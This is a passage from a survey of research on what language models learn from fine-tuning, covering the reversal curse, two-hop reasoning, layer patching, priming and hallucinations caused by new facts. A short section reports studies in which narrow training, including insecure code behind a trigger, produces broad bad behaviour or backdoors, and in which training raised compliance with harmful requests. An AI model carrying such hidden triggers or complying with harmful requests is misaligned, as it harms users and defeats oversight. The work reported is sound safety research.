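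Many everyday facts can have more than one correct answer when reversed. "Ilse Marwick founded the Tarn Institute" makes "Ilse Marwick" a correct answer to "Who founded the Tarn Institute?", but she may have had a co-founder. If the sentence said that she works there, a model that answered "Who works at the Tarn Institute?" with another name might be right. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, several people can share a birth date, so a question that gives only the date may not have a single answer. Such ambiguity is a much less plausible explanation for the near-zero score when the question gives all six details.

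### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

A model that fails a reversed question after fine-tuning may still be capable of the reasoning needed to answer it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of facts or put the facts in its prompt, and asked the same questions in both cases. For the largest sets, the prompt contained only a large sample of the facts.

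When tested on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, the model was nearly perfect if the facts were in the prompt but scored almost zero after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four names offered would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always chose names it had learned to produce during training, whatever the description.

Attention helps explain the gap. When the prompt contains the Marwick sentence, the model can attend from "Tarn Institute" in the question to the same words in the sentence, and from there to the name beside them. After fine-tuning, the sentence is no longer in the prompt, and the model has only the weight changes that helped to predict it.

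Fine-tuning did better when the facts supported each other. The team took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced all the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, and wrote 2,200 short documents about them. After fine-tuning on these, the model answered reversed questions correctly more often than chance. It may have inferred the answers from other facts instead of reversing the original one. If it has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the wings are a clue that eagles are birds. Putting the facts in the prompt still worked better, but neither method did well on categories about which the documents stated only one fact.

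Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to add to the training data. They asked a model to reword and reverse each sentence. They also showed it the full training set and asked for everything that follows from one chosen document. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences raised accuracy on reversed questions. For the celebrities, accuracy came close to that reached with the training text in the prompt, and for the nonsense categories it was often higher. As with EntiGraph, the added text states what the original only implied, including the reversed facts.

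The comparison has limits. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words lowered accuracy considerably, so nonsense words seem to make long prompts harder to use. A smaller Gemini model sometimes did worse when the facts were in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, although the added inferences helped it too.

### Training on the missing direction

A developer can also reverse the text mechanically. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once normally and once backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. The Marwick sentence becomes "Tarn Institute the founded Ilse Marwick", so the model has to predict Marwick after the institute. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. They also did better on standard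 tasks than ordinary models trained on the same text, though they had about twice the training. One hazard is that "Dogs are mammals" becomes "mammals are Dogs", so the model has to learn which texts run backwards.

Other researchers change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model pretrained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. A fine-tuning method that lets Llama use the text on both sides of a blank raised its score by about 70 points.

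Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two such methods. One trains a BERT-style model to restore hidden words. The other keeps next-token prediction but puts a copy of the sentence with a blank in front of the full sentence:

> \_\_\_\_ founded the Tarn Institute. Ilse Marwick founded the Tarn Institute.

When the model has to predict "Ilse Marwick", the institute has already appeared earlier in the text. Most of the training facts appeared in both orders, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one order.

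| Reversal test | Restoring hidden words | Blanked copy, then full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract entities, small models trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% |

Ordinary next-token training scored near zero. The columns don't rank the methods fairly, because the last two rows compare BERT-Large, which has 340 million weights, with a 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. In a more informative test, the team never hid the entity that answers the reversed question, and accuracy fell to 0% in all three rows. Reading in both directions is therefore not enough, and the model must practise predicting the missing name.

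Even that practice leaves a gap. Restoring "\_\_\_\_ founded the Tarn Institute" trains a model to find Marwick from an institute on the right of the blank, but a question puts the institute on the left. Jeon and colleagues offer an explanation for masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden words in any order. In their one-layer version, the institute's contribution to the score for Marwick is

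$$\alpha \, W_{\text{Marwick},\,\text{Tarn}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention that the blank pays to the institute. Position affects $\alpha$ but not $W$, so training with the institute on the right strengthens a number that the model can also use when it is on the left. The proof that attention carries over well enough needs assumptions that may not hold in practice, but experiments with two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, were consistent with it.

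### One fact or two?

Evidence from Coda-Forno and colleagues suggests that a model that answers correctly in both directions has stored the fact and its reverse separately, rather than as a single fact it can use either way. They recorded the activations in the feed-forward layers just before the model gave its answer, and found that the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart.

They also tested whether the activations for a fact and its reverse differ in a consistent way. For each fact, they subtracted the activations for the reverse from those for the original, then trained a linear probe to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. With the blanked-copy method, the probe could not distinguish a reversed fact from an unrelated one. With hidden words, it confused reversed facts mainly with other facts about the same entity.

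Some of the distance is unsurprising, because the model is about to produce "Tarn Institute" in one case and "Ilse Marwick" in the other. A linear probe would also miss a more complicated link between the two. Still, the simple network would lead us to expect separate entries. Masking trains both $W_{\text{Marwick},\,\text{Tarn}}$ and $W_{\text{Tarn},\,\text{Marwick}}$, but the two numbers need not be equal. A later correction to one direction could then leave the other unchanged, as happens with ROME edits.

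### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that a model can learn reversals from ordinary next-token training without any reversed facts. To facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", they add sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

A small example gives the idea behind their proof for a one-layer transformer. Let the columns of this matrix stand for the inputs Alice and Bob, and the rows for the outputs Alice and Bob:

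$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 1 at the bottom left is the trained fact, which leads from Alice to Bob. The identity sentences require the two 1s on the diagonal. Nothing in the training data fixes $x$, the link from Bob back to Alice. But under the proof's assumptions, gradient descent favours the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which for $x$ between 0 and 1 is

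$$\sqrt{(1-x)^2 + 4}$$

The norm is about 2.24 at $x = 0$ and falls to 2 at $x = 1$, so training fills in the reverse link. Without the identity sentences, the diagonal can be zero, and the norm is $1 + |x|$, which is smallest at $x = 0$. The proof also assumes that the network already represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband", which lets it choose Alice over Bob as the answer to "Who is Bob's wife?".

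The result was weaker in a real model. The team fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 randomly matched couples, and it answered about half of the reversed questions, compared with none when trained on the forward facts alone. The plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work, so the team had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and include each forward fact six times. The longer sentence already trains the model to produce Alice's name in answer to a question about a wife, so it is closer to reversed data than the plain sentence is.

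The model also tended to learn the shortcut of copying the name in the question, so it would say that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% when each "name" was a one-token number to 10% when names were three tokens long. Most full names are at least that long, so the method is not yet a practical remedy.

### Reasoning before answering

The remedies so far all change how a model learns the facts. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to search its memory before answering. After fine-tuning it on new facts, they showed it a few examples of useful reasoning written by another model. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct answers.

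This worked well when the model could reach the answer by combining several facts, including for reversed questions that it could answer indirectly, as in the example of the eagle's wings. The skill also carried over to a second set of facts that the model had not practised reasoning about. Adding inferences to the training data for the first set, as Lampinen and colleagues had done, did not help with the second.

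Strict reversals, which offer no indirect route to the answer, remained difficult. In one successful example, the model had to name a free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It went through people one by one, recalled what each was famous for, and rejected an architect, a hoverboard racer and many others. Every step went from a name to a description, the direction it had learned in training. This approach was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, which failed even with 16 attempts, but much less accurate than putting the facts in the prompt. The model sometimes recalled a description incorrectly, and it could only check the names it recalled.

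Coming up with names was fairly easy in the experiment, because there were only 120 people and the training data included practice at producing their names at random. To find the founder of the Tarn Institute in the same way, a model would have to come up with Ilse Marwick from among everyone it has read about.

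## When can a model reason from facts it was fine-tuned on?

A fine-tuned model can often combine two new facts if it writes out the step that connects them. If it has to answer immediately, it usually fails, unless it learned one of the facts in pretraining or both appeared in the same document. Yet a few training examples can teach a model an unstated rule, including a false one. Success seems to depend most on whether the model has seen the connecting step in many other examples.

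### Two new facts in one question

Researchers call a question such as "In which city is the institute that Ilse Marwick founded?" a two-hop question, because answering it means first identifying the institute and then recalling its city. Real facts make poor tests here too, because a model that can name the spouse of the singer of "Imagine" may have been trained on an article that mentions the song and Yoko Ono together.

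Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a city). They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on questions and answers about each individual fact, in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both directly and step by step. They used the other 243 chains to test whether the models could answer combined questions that weren't in the training data.

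All four models learned the single facts. They did well on the new combined questions when they could write out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they had to name the city immediately. In the two open models, the right city hadn't even become more likely, since the loss on the right answers was about the same as on answers shuffled between questions.

Llama 3 8B did better when the team changed where the facts came from.

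| Facts the model had to combine | Direct answers to combined questions |
|---|---|
| Two new facts from separate documents | Chance level |
| Two new facts from the same training document | Above chance |
| Two new facts in the prompt, among ten unrelated chains | Above chance |
| One new fact and one known from pretraining | About 20% correct |

The same-document result may not involve combining facts. If every document about Russ and Hay goes on to mention Showing, next-token training can link Russ to Showing directly. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. Training on EntiGraph's generated texts about pairs of entities probably benefits from the same effect.

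The last row is better evidence of reasoning. The team taught Llama invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked about real properties of Scala, such as its creator. No document links Nadia to Scala's creator, so the model has to combine the invented fact with the real one. Across 17 sets of invented facts, Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but answered only about 20% of the questions that required both. It can combine facts without writing out its reasoning, but not reliably.

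### Are the facts in the wrong order?

Feng and colleagues' experiments with frozen layers suggested that the second fact in a chain has to be stored later in the network than the first. The models might therefore have failed because Hay's birthplace was stored in earlier layers than Russ's marriage. But this can't be the only reason, because if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the chains would be in the right order and accuracy would be around 50%.

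Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by training the marriages in layers 0 to 12 and the birthplaces in layers 12 to 24, with all other layers frozen. The accuracy of direct answers stayed close to chance, though training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts, which may have contributed to this result. In another experiment, they added a penalty that pushed the activations in layer 10 to represent Hay when the model processed "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the couples used in this training, but not for new ones.

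Their own hypothesis is that the network may represent Hay differently as an output and as an input. "Russ is married to Hay" trains it to produce the name, while "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to respond to the name, and nothing forces the two representations to match. When the model writes out "Hay" in a step-by-step answer, the output becomes an input, which would explain why such answers work.

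The identity sentences from the reversal experiments fit this hypothesis. Ma and colleagues got the idea of using them from earlier work on two-hop questions, which found that such sentences can help a model combine facts it learned separately. "The name of Hay is Hay" trains the network to output Hay when given Hay as input, and might bring its input and output representations of Hay closer together. Pretraining may already have done this for a well-known link such as Scala, but that is only a guess, and Balesni and colleagues describe the success with Scala as surprising.

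### The Knowing-Using Gap

Dai and colleagues found a similar failure with facts from real databases, and corrected many of the wrong answers by intervening inside the network. Two of their biomedical facts are that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. A model has to combine these facts to answer the question "Which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo?" Before training, the models could answer only 4% to 5% of the questions about single facts.

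After LoRA training on 1,000 facts, Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of them but correctly answered only 12.4% of the chained questions. The researchers call this the Knowing-Using Gap. The model correctly answered 77.4% of questions about what two things have in common, but a model can get these right by recalling a fact about just one of the two. For example, the protein that carries both the drugs Acitretin and Propiolactone is ALB, which is also the memorised answer for each drug separately.

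The gap is partly a delay between memorising facts and being able to reason from them. In separate runs, the team taught Qwen2.5-3B only the facts behind a single chained question. The model memorised the facts after about 11 passes through the data and, in the runs where it learned to answer the chained question reliably, did so after about 17. Across all runs, it answered only 32% of the chained questions by the end of training. Full fine-tuning raised this to 61%, but made almost no difference to two Llama models, which stayed at about 30%.

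Writing out the reasoning helped less here than in the experiments with invented couples. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on chained questions rose from 12.4% to 39.0% when the prompt asked for two steps. One likely reason is that Balesni and colleagues had trained their models on hundreds of step-by-step answers, while this model had been fine-tuned only on single facts. The scoring may also have contributed, because Dai and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model left out the label "Answer:".

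### Moving a representation between layers

To find out whether the missing information was somewhere in the network, Dai and colleagues used a procedure they call self-patching:

1. Run the chained question and save the vector for "embryo" after every layer.
2. Run the same question again, but at one chosen layer, replace the vector for "embryo" with the one saved from another layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check the answer.
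4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so there are 784 pairs of source and target layers, including 28 that copy a vector to its own layer and change nothing. When the team used the best pair for each question, accuracy rose from 12.4% to 50.4%.

The vectors here come from the same run that failed, whereas causal tracing restores activations from a run that gave the right answer. The patch therefore adds nothing the network hadn't already computed. If moving a vector fixes the answer, the network probably had useful information in a place where the later steps couldn't use it.

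The most effective patches moved vectors from early or late layers into the middle ones. The team concludes that fine-tuning stores facts in layers that allow direct recall, but that the facts don't reach the middle layers, where the model combines them. The patches from late layers fit this explanation well. A late vector contains more information about the embryo, and putting it back into a middle layer lets the network try again to look up the drug.

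The patches from early layers are harder to explain, because an early vector has had less processing than the one it replaces. Perhaps the skipped layers add something that interferes. That would still be a routing problem, but it would not be caused by the fact being stored too late.

The timing of the effect also supports the team's explanation. They looked at runs in which the model eventually learned to answer the chained question without help. When the model had just memorised the facts, at least one patch already produced the right answer in 73% of these runs for Llama 3.1 8B and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B. Without a patch, the models could answer at that point in only 12% and 5% of the runs, respectively.

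### Choosing the best layers afterwards

The score of 50.4% overstates what anyone could achieve in practice. It counts a question as answered if any of the 784 pairs gives the right answer, and picking that pair requires already knowing the answer. With so many attempts, some successes could be luck.

As a control, the team inserted the vector of an entity from an unrelated question. This raised accuracy from 12.4% to 19.4%, so disturbing the network can help a little even without relevant information. But the team copied each control vector only to the layer it came from, which allows 28 attempts per question instead of 784, so the control probably underestimates the effect of luck.

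Two other checks suggest that luck isn't the main explanation. In runs where the model had never learned to answer the chained question, patching the entity gave the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 14% for a random token. The team also took vectors from the question about the single fact and inserted them into the chained question. In Qwen2.5-3B, these worked at much the same pairs of layers as before (correlation 0.80). Choosing one pair using some of the questions and testing it on the rest would give a fairer estimate of the size of the effect.

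### Training the middle layers

Dai and colleagues then built a training method on this diagnosis, with the pair of layers fixed in advance. It adds a penalty that pulls the entity's vector in the middle of the network towards its vector in a later layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert h^{\text{mid}} - h^{\text{late}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h^{\text{late}}\rVert^2}$$

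Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual loss on the answer, $h^{\text{mid}}$ and $h^{\text{late}}$ are the vectors halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the entity has several tokens, the penalty is averaged over them. The late vector is a fixed target for the penalty. Training uses only questions about single facts, and the finished model needs no patching.

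| Model | Chained questions, ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty ($\lambda = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

Recall of the single facts stayed at about 98%. The improvement appeared in all twelve paired runs, but even the best model still failed more than four-fifths of the chained questions. The team tested only models with 1 to 3 billion weights.

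In pilot runs with Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised accuracy from 10.2% to 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised it to 15.9%. Since both directions helped, the results don't show that facts specifically need to move from late layers to middle ones. The penalty makes the entity's vector almost identical at the two depths, so it may help by letting more layers use the same representation.

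### Paris, Munich and the crab

A new fact is more useful to a model if the model can connect it to what it already knows. Mehri and Schütze ran experiments in October 2026 with random labels, such as "crab" for places in Europe and "zebra" for places in Asia. They found that models make this connection best when a linear probe can already decode the relation behind the labels.

The training text presents the animals as emblems in a novel, so the model doesn't have to learn anything false about the real world. The model is trained on the statement that the emblem of Paris shows the crab, and then has to name Munich's animal in answer to a question with new wording.

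A toy example shows why it should help if a linear probe can read the continent. Suppose the network describes each place with two numbers, one for its continent and one for whether it is a capital:

$$z_{\text{Paris}} = (2, 1), \qquad z_{\text{Munich}} = (2, -1), \qquad z_{\text{Tokyo}} = (-2, 1)$$

If the score for "crab" is $w \cdot z$, one training step on Paris adds a positive multiple of $z_{\text{Paris}}$ to $w$. The score for every other place then changes in proportion to its dot product with Paris:

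$$z_{\text{Paris}} \cdot z_{\text{Munich}} = 4 - 1 = 3, \qquad z_{\text{Paris}} \cdot z_{\text{Tokyo}} = -4 + 1 = -3$$

Learning about Paris therefore makes "crab" more likely for Munich and less likely for Tokyo. If the network encoded continents in a more tangled way, later layers might still recall that Munich is in Europe, but this training step wouldn't carry over to Munich as well.

A model's recall of the original relation predicted its accuracy on untrained subjects less well than linear readability did. The correlation with accuracy was 0.63 to 0.74 for recall, compared with 0.87 to 0.92 for linear readability. The correlation for recall fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after the team controlled for linear readability. Mehri and Schütze call facts "active" if they support this kind of learning and "inert" if the model can only recall them.

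The linear probe also predicts the models' mistakes better than the original model's recall does, though it leaves most of them unexplained. If a model answers "zebra" for Munich, it has treated Munich as if it were in Asia. The team translated 37,571 wrong labels back into the answers they stood for and compared them with the probe's top three answers for the same subject. The top three included the wrong answer in 21.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the team shuffled the wrong answers between subjects. For the original model's own top three answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

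### Piecing together a fact that no document states

Models can sometimes recover a fact from evidence scattered across many documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between named cities and one referred to only by a code name. The model could then identify that city as Paris without seeing the distances in its prompt or writing out any reasoning. They also found that this kind of inference is unreliable, especially in smaller models.

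In the same way, three documents might give only the Tarn Institute's distances from Oslo (305 kilometres), Stavanger (160) and Trondheim (430). Each distance fits a circle of places, but together they place the institute in Bergen. A model that already knows the distances between Norwegian cities could lower its loss on all three documents by representing the institute as in Bergen. That may be easier to learn than three unrelated numbers.

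This makes it harder to keep a claim out of a model by filtering its training data. None of the three documents states where the institute is, so a filter that checks them one at a time would find nothing to remove.

### One mechanism for true and false conclusions

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the same mechanism produces both useful and false inferences. They fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, on facts about invented people in five groups. Everyone in a group lived in the same city, and for a fifth of them the training data also gave the language they spoke. The models then had to predict the language of the others.

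The other versions of the experiment used arbitrary associations. In one, everyone in a given country used the same programming language. If several people in the training data live in France and code in Java, a model may infer that Raul, who also lives in France, codes in Java. The team ranked the expected answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the best rank.

| Association | Average rank, best model | Average rank, worst model |
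|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 | 1.28 |

A model that knew only that the answer was one of the five languages, and guessed among them, would have an average rank of 2, so the worst results don't show that the model learned the association. When a city was paired with the wrong language, the model may have preferred the real one. But every model's average rank was better than 2 on sports and music, which have no obvious connection.

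"Hallucination" may be too strong a word for some of these answers. If everyone in the data who lives in France codes in Java, then Java is a sensible guess for Raul, and the model's mistake is stating that guess as a fact.

The theory relies on the same preference for a small nuclear norm that Ma and colleagues used. Let the columns of this matrix stand for Alice and Raul, and the rows for "France" and "Java":

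$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

In the training data, both people live in France and Alice codes in Java, but $x$, the link from Raul to Java, is unspecified. As with the identity bridge, the nuclear norm is smallest at $x = 1$, so the trained model links Raul to Java. The calculation would be the same if the bottom row stood for "French", because it doesn't depend on whether living in France makes people speak French or code in Java.

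The result depends on attention having separate output and value matrices, as it does in real transformers. Huang and colleagues prove, for a simplified one-layer transformer, that training then favours a small nuclear norm. If theorists merge the two matrices into one to simplify the mathematics, training instead favours a small sum of squared entries. Here, that sum is $3 + x^2$, which is smallest at $x = 0$, so the model learns nothing about Raul's programming language.

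The theory also explains why a few examples are enough. Let $m_{\text{both}}$ be the number of people in each group for whom the data gives both facts, and $m_{\text{one}}$ the number for whom it gives only one. In the one-layer model, the expected answer for the second set of people beats every alternative by at least

$$\min\left(\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{both}}}{m_{\text{one}}}},\; 1\right)$$

on a scale where the margin for trained answers is at least 1. If a fifth of each group has both facts, the bound is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$, and even a single example keeps it above zero. In the large models, about four examples per group were enough to teach an association. The proof assumes a fixed attention pattern, so it can only suggest why this happens in full-sized networks.

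### What separates the successes from the failures?

Four examples per group taught these models an association, but 450 worked chains didn't teach Balesni and colleagues' models to answer directly about new couples. The structure of the data probably explains much of the difference. Many of the invented people live in the same city, so a model that has linked that city to a language can use the link for everyone there. The same is true of the many places in Europe that share the crab.

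Hay, however, is married only to Russ, so knowing where other people's spouses were born gives no clue about where Hay was born. To answer, the model has to learn the general procedure of finding a person's spouse and then looking up the spouse's birthplace. It can do this in writing, but the training didn't teach it to do so internally.

Balesni and colleagues mention a related limitation. Each linking person in their data appears in two single facts and one combined fact, and earlier work on small models found that the ratio of combined to single facts affects whether a model learns to combine them. None of these studies varied how many people share a link while keeping everything else the same, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

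If this is right, a model that learns "The Tarn Institute is in Bergen" has a reasonable chance of saying that the institute is in Norway, because it learned about Bergen in pretraining. It will probably fail to name the city where Marwick's institute is, unless it first writes down "the Tarn Institute". Developers can avoid this failure by adding the conclusion to the training data. A false claim that the institute is in Stockholm might also change the model's answer about the country, but would be less likely to affect conclusions that depend on a second planted fact.

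### Narrow training, broad changes

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can also change a model's behaviour on others. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds. The model began to act as if it were from the 19th century in general, as Terry (2026) explains in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. This resembles the example of the unnamed city, because a single assumption about the date makes all the bird names easier to predict.

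In other work, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* that when the insecure code appeared only after a trigger, the broader bad behaviour also needed the trigger. A backdoor can therefore affect far more than the behaviour in its training examples.

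Some broad changes after fine-tuning are not sensible inferences from the training data. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states, using about 100 examples for each. He expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Both models' political answers changed, but in similar ways and with no clear partisan direction. For example, both gave answers that were more supportive of gun rights and of abortion.

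Perhaps the models had only learned to express opinions, since the original model usually denied having any. They had also become less coherent and sometimes couldn't explain their answers. A third model, trained on opinions about something other than sport, would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

Hunter and colleagues studied 24 traits in three models, using prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to strengthen one trait at a time. Other traits typically changed by about a quarter as much as the targeted trait. Some of these changes were unwelcome. For example, fine-tuning on examples of cooperation made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The team ran each combination only once, and another AI model scored the answers, so individual results are less certain than the overall pattern.

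These side effects were hard to predict from the training data. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of at most about 0.35 with the changes after fine-tuning, while results from fine-tuning other models on the same trait had a correlation of 0.71. For now, fine-tuning another model on a dataset is a better guide to its side effects than asking a model to predict them.

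## What do new facts do to the rest of the model's knowledge?

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. The damage is small while the model has learned only a few of the new facts, and grows as it learns the rest. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, though the word usually covers any fluent but false output. A surprising word in a new training sentence can also turn up in answers to unrelated questions. Several remedies work, but most require developers to find out first what the model already knows.

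### Four degrees of knowing a fact

The worked examples in a prompt can change a model's answer, so one answer is not a reliable test of what the model knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) put each question to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, with ten different sets of examples. For each set, they recorded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token, plus 16 answers sampled at random from its probabilities. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the facts into four groups.

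| Group | 10 most probable answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Not used | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Not used | 23% |
| Weakly known | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

For example, the model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, so that fact is "highly known". When asked for the capital of Toledo District, it sometimes gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes said Belmopan, so that fact is "maybe known".

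### Learned last, at a cost

The team then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions and varied the share of unknown facts in each set. The test questions were about other people, places and things, so the training answers could not help with them. A change in test accuracy therefore mostly reflects how well the model uses what it already knew.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. When training stopped at that peak, which is called early stopping, removing the unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes the model had learned everything in the training set, and the unknown examples had clearly reduced its accuracy.

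The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unknown.

| Test questions | Early stopping | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Highly known | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Maybe known | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| Weakly known | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | 0.6% | 3.2% |

By the end, the model was wrong on 44% of the questions that it had answered correctly with all ten prompts before fine-tuning.

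Gekhman and colleagues summarised the runs on all their mixtures with a regression:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer so far. For example, if half the dataset is known and the model has learned 90% of the known half and 10% of the unknown half early in training, then $N_{\text{known}}/N$ is 0.45 and $N_{\text{unknown}}/N$ is 0.05. By the end of training, when the model has learned every example, both are 0.5.

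$$\text{early: } 36.9 + 7.3(0.45) - 8.3(0.05) \approx 39.8$$

$$\text{end: } 36.9 + 7.3(0.5) - 8.3(0.5) = 36.4$$

The formula predicts that accuracy will fall by 3.4 percentage points. The measured accuracy for this mixture fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% at the end of training. The formula gets the size of the fall roughly right, but the accuracy it predicts is too low at both stages.

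Training on unknown facts also harmed performance on kinds of question that were absent from the training data. For instance, a model trained on unknown facts about where places are may do worse on who founded a company. The coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0 for these new kinds of question, compared with −8.3 for the kinds in the training data.

### Priming

Training on even one new text can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. After training on a passage claiming that people associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*.

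They used an AI model to write 1,320 texts, ranging from plain true statements to scrambled words. Each text led up to one of twelve keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. In a separate run for each text, the team inserted it into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches, while the model otherwise trained on ordinary instructions or Wikipedia. They then measured how much more likely the keyword $w$ had become after other prompts $c$ on the same theme:

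$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over } c \text{ of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid c)}$$

If training raises the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of the sand typically is" from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio for that prompt is 100. The model would still rarely produce the word, so a high score doesn't always mean that the model has begun to give wrong answers.

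The probability that the model gave to a new text's keyword before training on the text predicted priming better than seven other measurements, including the text's length and the model's overall loss on it. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was higher. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and appeared after only three presentations of a text, 20 batches apart. It was much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data.

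Sun and colleagues say they don't yet know why surprising words have wider effects. One possible explanation is that the weights must change more to make such a word likely. This would fit the results in PaLM 2, where priming rose together with memorisation during the first few training steps, but in Gemma and Llama it didn't.

The researchers found two ways to reduce priming. The first is to rewrite the text so that earlier words make the surprising word more likely. For example, "The institute's roof is vermilion" might become "The institute's roof is a bright orange-red, the shade that painters call vermilion". On the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. The result supports the idea that a word's low probability causes priming, although rewriting a text changes more than the probability of that word.

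The second method discards the largest 8% of the weight changes. In PaLM 2, it cut priming by a median of 96% without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. The team found this by accident, and it is surprising because other research suggests that the largest changes hold most of what a model learns. With both methods, the models still memorised the keyword in its original context, but the memorisation score doesn't measure extraction.

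### Which new facts do the most harm?

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, separated kinds of fact that earlier experiments had mixed together. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, subject of study and university, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of those 2,000 people and tested it on the other half. In each of four further runs, they replaced the fine-tuning questions about one attribute with questions about the same attribute for the 1,000 people the model had never read about.

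| Attribute with unknown answers | Accuracy on this attribute, all training facts known | Accuracy on this attribute, its training facts unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Subject | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on the other three attributes never fell by more than 3.2 points, perhaps because the training data still included those attributes for known people. Accuracy on a set of real-world questions fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

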